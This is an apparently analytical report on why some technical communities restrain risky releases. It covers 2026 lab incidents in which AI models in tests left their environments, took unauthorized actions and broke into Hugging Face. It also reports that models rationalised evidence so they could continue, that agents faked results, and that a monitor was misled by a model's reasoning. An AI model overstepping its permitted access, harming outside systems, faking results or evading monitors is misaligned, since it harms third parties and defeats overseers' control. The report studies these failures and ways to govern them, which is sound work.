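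In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of how the models had behaved and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a group of tests with internet access. Anthropic found the omission in August while gathering material for METR, so the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

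All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. People at OpenAI saw warnings and did not stop the tests. Anthropic's account describes no such warnings from staff, and the company's main failure seems to have been that nobody was watching closely enough.

Another part of the assessment is more reminiscent of NASA. Anthropic attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' tests, so it regards the incidents as more severe examples of known problems. NASA also knew that its seals eroded before it saw how badly they could fail.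 Unlike NASA, Anthropic had made the problem public, and it reports less of the slanted reasoning in newer models. But staff and readers can get used to a fault that appears in one system card after another.

Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too much on what they wrote. In July, Anthropic had focused on a configuration error that engineers could correct, much as OpenAI's responders had focused on repairing a damaged service. Its further investigation showed that correcting the error would not have solved the problem with the models.

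Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation is broader than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. It also covers records from outside the incident period, which could help investigators find out whether anyone overlooked a warning.

Isolation from the internet would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

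Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, according to 杨. Similar failures at four companies suggest that OpenAI's culture is only part of the explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both removed safeguards to measure what their models could do, then relied on barriers that failed to contain them. If other laboratories do the same, engineers may see the practice as normal only because it is industry standard.

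The Times found that OpenAI had the most incidents, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. But the count also depends on how thoroughly each company searched, so it alone is not enough to judge which company is safest.

### Competition and dissent

Competition gives every laboratory a reason to keep testing on schedule, because a delay may let a rival release first. Joshua Saxe, an AI security executive, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a company that had grown very quickly and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its systems. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, summarizing an Axios report from November, describes employees at both companies who accuse managers of putting competition ahead of safety.

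After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company was willing to give up some speed after a public failure, but the employees' emails months earlier had apparently changed nothing.

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Such a letter can influence policy, but it does not ensure that an engineer who sees something strange during a test can get someone to stop it.

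In the fall, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company fired him over how he communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work and said she had asked for it to be removed.

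OpenAI replied that all three had repeatedly violated its policies on sensitive information and that their conduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. In a memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

The former employees also said the firings had made their colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings, because the remaining staff know little except that people who worked with outside investigators lost their jobs. But the claim comes from the people who were fired, and nobody has published a survey of those who stayed.

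### Safety culture in other industries

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear safety experts popularized the term "safety culture" for the attitudes and habits that determine whether an organization gives safety the attention it needs. Researchers have since looked for these habits in organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents.

In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that even the lowest-ranking members of a deck crew had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior first. The Navy did not punish people who stopped operations and turned out to be wrong. The public record does not show whether OpenAI's on-call staff had similar authority in June, or what they expected to happen if they halted an important test over a false alarm.

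Aviation has also made it safer to report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of errors and near misses to a program run by NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalize pilots. OpenAI says it has internal channels for concerns, but the two employees in the Times report wrote to executives who also wanted the models released on time.

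Incident counts can mislead. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with more open leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss them. So a laboratory that discloses many incidents may be more careless than its competitors, or it may be more honest.

These lessons have limits, because carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and learn to recognize a dangerous one, while laboratories test models whose abilities are new. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that when a system is very complicated and its parts affect one another quickly, some accidents will happen however careful people are. If he is right, a laboratory also needs barriers that limit the damage when its staff misjudge a warning.

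### OpenAI's plan and the outside auditors

OpenAI's new procedures reverse the burden of proof, so responders have to establish that a test can safely continue. The doubters at NASA, by contrast, had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. If OpenAI's monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Tracing an alert to a test would therefore not be enough to keep the test running.

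The plan also addresses the separation between teams by naming which safety and security staff must take part in a response and who decides whether to stop or restart a test. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if no one answers an alert.

The new rule could still weaken in practice. If nearly every alert is a false alarm, responders may start dismissing alerts by habit, much as users of coding agents habitually approve almost every request. OpenAI could check for this by recording how often staff dismiss alerts and having someone else review a sample. The monitors can also miss real incidents. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed its most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated.

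The plan does less to address pressure from release dates. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee provides oversight. If executives put a deadline first, as the Times reports they did, a faster alert system may not change their priorities.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

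On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to a more general form of oversight by signing a White House accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reflects how little legal force it has. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

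The companies set deadlines on December 3. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that they must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are supposed to have standards for their internal controls and independent committees to review their compliance with the agreement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January deadline.

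The companies have not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls will monitor. They also plan to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may begin without an agreed definition of adequate. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who is too critical. NASA's internal safety staff lacked independence for a similar reason.

An audit of written procedures alone might not have caught OpenAI's mistakes, because on June 27 the monitoring tool worked, responders investigated and on-call staff gave advice. To see that something was wrong, an auditor would have needed to read the alert itself, learn what another team had seen in May and ask why the test was still running.

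## Why some communities came to restrain releases and others did not

Of the eight communities, only the security hackers developed a norm about release that much of their field still follows. Several others adopted rules, but mostly to protect their own members or because an outside company left them little choice.

| Case | Who bears the harm | Can they answer back? | Can anyone fix the problem after disclosure? | Do people know who the developers are? | Who controls distribution | Main sanction | What changed |
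|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hackers | Software users and vendors | Vendors can, most users can't | Usually, with a patch | By handle at first, later often by name | Nobody, since anyone can publish | Ridicule for vendors, arrest for hackers | Finders tell the vendor first and set a deadline |
| Game modders | Voice actors | Only after finding the clone | No, players keep their copies | Mostly by username | Nexus Mods and similar sites | Removal after a complaint | AI labels, but actors must still complain |
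| Face-swapping project | Mostly women in sexual videos | Rarely | No | Leaders are known in the project, some contributors hide | Nobody, once the code is public | Bans from the project's chat, pressure from GitHub and Google | A code of conduct and no help with pornography |
| Civitai | Mostly women whom models copy | Rarely with effect | No | Mostly by username | Civitai, until people download | Loss of card payments | A ban on models of real people |
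| GPT-2 and GPT-4chan | Targets of deception and abuse | Rarely | Partly, with detectors | Yes | The developer, then the hosting site | Argument, an open letter, blocked downloads | A staged release, but no procedure for later models |
| Uncensored models | Victims of users' crimes | Rarely | Not in copies people already have | Some of the best known, yes | Hugging Face, until people download | Occasional removals | Little |
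| Hobbyists' agents | Owners, sometimes strangers | Owners can | Often, with updates and safer settings | OpenClaw's developers yes, many owners no | The project sets defaults, owners can change them | Criticism and security reports | Scanned add-ons and optional review, same default |
| OpenAI's tests | Hugging Face and other companies | Yes | Security holes yes, model behavior less surely | Yes | OpenAI | Bad publicity, a state subpoena | Wider monitoring and rules for pausing tests |

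### Testing the explanations

Restraint might depend on whether victims can object. Microsoft could dispute L0pht's claims in the press, while many women whose faces appear in Civitai's adapters never find out. But being able to complain is not enough. Soon after Civitai opened, the artist SamDoesArts objected to a model that imitated his style. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that Civitai's staff emailed him to say his complaint had inspired many more copies and they were holding a contest for the best one. Hobbyists who let agents run without approvals are an even clearer exception, because they are the people most likely to be harmed.

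The hackers' norm takes the form of a 90-day wait before disclosure because the vendor can use that time to write a patch. But the possibility of a fix doesn't explain restraint in general. Modders strictly protect one another's files although no patch is involved, and OpenAI continued testing when it could have fixed the weaknesses in its test environment.

Developers who use their real names have more to lose, and this seems to have made some hackers more careful. However, Kilcher and Hartford released their models under their own names, while the anonymous creator of DeepNude withdrew the program within days, although he and his colleagues later sold it. Using a real name encourages restraint only if the people whose opinions the developer values disapprove of the release. People who download uncensored models, for example, admire the developers for removing refusals.

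Control over distribution determines whether a community can enforce a rule, but not whether it will adopt one. The face-swapping project had recognizable leaders and a firm norm against abusive pornography, yet it could not stop people who already had the code. Civitai controlled its own site but hosted models of real women for two years. In April 2024 it advertised a private storage feature that let members keep access to models the site had deleted.

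Outside pressure has changed behavior most reliably. Civitai banned models of real people when it needed new payment partners. The law also influenced the hackers, some of whom began to publicize flaws in the mid-1990s after a wave of high-profile arrests, according to Goerzen and Coleman. But pressure favors whoever can apply it, regardless of the harm. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's president, citing a clause in the underlying software's license that forbade political activity. The company said the rights holder had asked for the removal, but women whose likenesses circulate on the site have had less success getting models removed.

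No single factor explains all eight cases. The security case stands out mainly because both sides had something to trade. Vendors wanted time and silence, hackers wanted credit, jobs and freedom from prosecution, and each could hurt the other if talks failed. Modders' respect for one another's files fits this explanation too, since the same modder may want to borrow a file one month and protect one the next. But a voice actor has nothing to offer a modder who has already extracted her lines from the game. Leahy is a partial exception because he withheld his copy of GPT-2 without being offered anything in return, though the copy was too weak to be worth much.

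### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a more general account of why disclosure suits software. They ask whether publishing research will help people who want to misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. They leave out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their answer is only part of a decision about release.

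Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." Ready-made tools widen this zone to include people with very little skill. An adapter that reproduces an actress's face is an extreme example, because the person who downloads it does not need to know how to make one.

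Publication helps defenders if it teaches them something new and leads more people to look for a solution, provided that a good solution exists and is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw themselves, so secrecy protects users less.

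Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the habits of a profession that could fix flaws by sending out a patch, but locks could not be fixed that way.

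Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the master-key problem because it exploits the way people live. They describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize one another by voice, which nobody would want to change. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging real speakers. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector.

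A person's vulnerability to deepfakes is even harder to fix. A woman cannot replace her face or withdraw every photograph of it, and warning her that a new model exists doesn't help her protect herself. Detection may help a website remove a deepfake video, but proving that the video is fake does not undo the harm. Publishing a better face-swapping model therefore helps abusers without giving her a comparable defense.

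Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They wrote in 2020, when their main example was GPT-2, which did little known damage. By 2026 many disputes concerned models that find software flaws. Publication works best in computer security, where a report of one flaw gives a vendor one thing to fix. That advantage may not extend to these models, because they can find flaws faster than maintainers can check and patch them.

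Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common defense that someone else would soon publish the same work. They argue that a researcher should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to make. This is a good reply to the face-swapping developers, who could each use their rivals as an excuse. It conflicts with the marginal-risk test, which counts only the harm a release adds. Their question is more useful for choosing a norm, though the marginal-risk test is better for predicting the effect of one release.

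### The case that openness protects defenders

The break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of open models a strong example. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the company's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on the company's own computers, so the evidence also stayed away from outside providers.

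Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that within a week of OpenAI's announcement, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source defensive tools. Responders need to act quickly and may be unable to send evidence elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that open models make defenders less dependent on a few closed providers.

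The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse them in an emergency, but weaker evidence that everyone needs one. Commey suggests that a provider could approve a model for responders to run themselves without publishing it, or could lift restrictions for identified responders during an incident. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned toward thinking that attackers would benefit more than defenders, at least in the short term.

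Commey's mathematical model shows why each side may be partly right. Withholding an AI model delays only people who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. A well-funded criminal group might steal the model or use a foreign equivalent, while a small organization defending its network might have neither option. Suppose a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of *λ* per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), which is also the average share of the model's usefulness that publication would add for the group at that date.

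Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, publication would add 39 percent of the model's usefulness for sophisticated attackers and 50 percent for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes, would gain nearly 100 percent. Withholding the model would therefore hinder defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it would hinder opportunistic attackers most.

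Whether that favors publication depends on how much harm each group would do and how well defenders would use the model. Commey compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and each is best under some assumptions. No one has measured the rates. The answer is clearer for deepfakes than for hacking, because casual users do much of the harm and the women they target can't defend themselves by running the same model.

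### Matching remedies to the three processes

Drift best describes the hobbyists who run agents without approvals, and it may explain part of what happened at OpenAI. Better arguments will do little for someone like Willison, who already considers the practice risky. A check that still works after people relax, such as a sandbox that is on by default, would help.

A laboratory needs people who can stop a test without permission from whoever set the release date. In its technical report, OpenAI promises escalation rules for unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get past another company's security. These rules should make it harder for staff to explain away a familiar alert, as long as someone outside the testing team checks that staff follow them.

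The face-swapping developers fit neutralization better, as do the modders who promised to remove a voice clone if the actor objected. They already accepted that some uses were wrong, so a critic can appeal to a standard they share. Because Sykes and Matza thought that justifications often come before the act, a critic should try to answer them before the release. The critic must also concede whatever is true in them. For example, a critic can admit that the face-swapping developers could not prevent all abuse, then ask how many people a simple safeguard would discourage, so that the developers have to decide whether to add one.

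Shevlane and Dafoe offer another way to examine a justification, by asking where it came from. Security researchers often say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves. That is reasonable when users can install a patch or switch products, but disclosure does nothing for a person depicted in a deepfake. Developers may sincerely repeat the claim without noticing that the conditions that made it true are missing.

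Other groups had no such norm. Most modders had no rule about actors' voices, Civitai's members could copy real people without asking, and Hartford openly rejected the idea that his own models should refuse him. Auditors can't check whether a group follows a standard it never adopted, and appealing to guilt won't work on Hartford because he is defending a principle. Rules from hosting sites and legislators are more promising for these groups. Persuasion worked somewhat better among AI researchers in 2019, who also lacked a rule on release, because many of them wanted one.

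Such rules can easily be too broad. Anderljung and Hazell propose weighing a restriction by two ratios. One compares the harm from misuse with the benefit of legitimate use, and the other compares how much the restriction reduces each. If misuse of a site's models does half as much harm as legitimate use does good, a rule that prevents 80 percent of the harm and 10 percent of the benefit scores 0.5 × 8, or 4. The harm it prevents is four times the benefit it removes. Closing the site would prevent all of the harm but also remove all of the benefit, and would score only 0.5.

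Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, by removing harmful content or punishing the person responsible, because more of the facts are known by then. They make an exception for tools such as DeepNude, which they think should not exist. Acting later also does little for a victim whose video has already spread. Lawmakers could instead give companies a reason to prevent misuse by others. American law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorized charges to $50, which encourages banks to invest in fraud prevention. Making hosting sites pay for some of the harm from models they ignored might have a similar effect, though it could also lead them to delete satire and research.

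Laws can also fail to cover a model that causes harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed for the breach, which was for internal research only. A law that regulates only released models would not prevent harm from models that companies never intended to release.

This matching of remedies to processes rests more on the theories than on any test. Most communities need more than one remedy. OpenAI lacked a clear rule about when to stop a test, so it needed a better rule as well as someone to check it. Pressure from GitHub seems to have influenced the face-swapping leaders at least as much as any argument.

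### What laboratories and hobbyists could borrow

Frontier laboratories could also adopt a credible deadline, a fixed period after which outside researchers could safely publish the flaws they find. Researchers would then not have to rely on a company's willingness to listen. The New York Times reports that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI and that the company at first dismissed their findings, much as Microsoft had dismissed L0pht's. OpenAI says it acts promptly on reported problems.

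They would also need a report that companies can act on. When Longpre and colleagues consulted both groups, people who found flaws wanted a short form, while companies wanted more detail. Naming the model is often not enough, because the same model may behave differently in an app, on a website or inside another company's product. The researchers tried to satisfy both groups with a shared form.

Much of the computer security case does not carry over to AI. A hacker in 1998 could take apart a copy of Windows at home, but no outsider can test a model that exists only inside a laboratory. Hackers had leverage because they were independent, whereas the investigators who visited OpenAI needed an invitation. A company also cannot patch the copies of an open-weight model that other people hold, and a fault in a model's behavior may remain after developers correct whatever exposed it.

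Early access for defenders is the closest equivalent to telling a vendor first. In Commey's model, it gives them a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year, and the public release comes after *τ* years, the chance of a head start is *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

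If defenders need six months on average (*μ* = 2) and *λ* is again 0.95, a six-month delay succeeds about 52 percent of the time. A one-year delay succeeds about 64 percent of the time, but even an unlimited delay would succeed only about 68 percent of the time, because attackers may find a substitute first. Helping defenders install patches faster would raise that maximum.

The people early access should help may also resist it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that security researchers have long valued openness, partly because it lets people with no institutional affiliation contribute. Under a restricted program, the company decides who counts as a defender. Independent researchers like the L0pht members of the 1990s might not qualify.

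Hobbyists could borrow the distinction that Bugtraq's moderators made between knowledge of flaws and data about victims. A model-sharing site could host general image tools but refuse adapters that depict private individuals. Hobbyists could also contact the affected person before publishing, as hackers contact vendors, but they would have to treat silence as a refusal. When a vendor doesn't reply by the deadline, the hacker publishes without its consent because secrecy leaves users exposed. A modder would still need an actor's permission, since the actor's silence exposes nobody to danger.

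However, Goerzen and Coleman argue that many of the hackers became less oppositional when they joined the industry, and that companies do not pay security staff to question a harmful business model. They suggest looking to outsiders who test products for abuse. In 2016, for example, the news organization ProPublica showed that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting tools to exclude groups of people from seeing housing advertisements. Journalists who searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models of real women did similar work, though neither company had agreed to a deadline for responding.

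### Limits of the comparison

This report includes these eight cases because they became notorious. That makes harm and public conflict look more typical than they are, and it leaves out communities that settled the same questions quietly. Eight cases that differ in at least seven ways are also too few to isolate the effect of any one factor. The idea that restraint depends on having something to trade came from these cases, so they can't test it independently.

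The cases also overlap. Hugging Face hosted GPT-4chan, copies of Civitai's deleted models and thousands of uncensored models before OpenAI's agents broke into it. Its decisions affected several rows of the table, so those rows are not independent evidence. The communities also differ in kind. OpenAI is a company with managers and staff, while "hobbyists who run agents" describes people who may never have spoken to one another.

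Several cases also rest on thin evidence. The face-swapping case relies on eleven interviews, the voice-cloning case on press reports and forum posts, and the OpenAI case mostly on the company's own account. The study of Civitai's 40 million images is much larger, but it can't show what members believed.

A decision not to release a tool leaves little evidence. If 90 of 100 developers abandon a risky tool and 10 publish theirs, someone who studies only published tools will find 10 developers and no restraint. Some of the 90 may have stopped for ethical reasons, while others got bored or couldn't make the tool work. Researchers could ask developers about abandoned projects, though people may remember their motives as better than they were.

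*Moderating Model Marketplaces* comes closest to comparing these communities directly. It examines the policies and public discussions of GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai up to early 2024, and finds that such sites hesitate to remove a model with any plausible benefit. They prefer to make it harder to use, for instance by requiring an account or disabling an online demonstration. But the paper doesn't compare the beliefs of the people who upload models, or measure whether the added difficulty reduced abuse.

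GitHub may have the records to measure part of that. It put the face-swapping code behind a login in 2018 and seems to have removed the requirement the following year, so it could check its logs for a change in downloads. A hosting site could also ask a random half of the people uploading a model of a real person to confirm that the person had agreed, then compare how many in each half completed the upload. Researchers would also have to check whether those who gave up posted the same model elsewhere.
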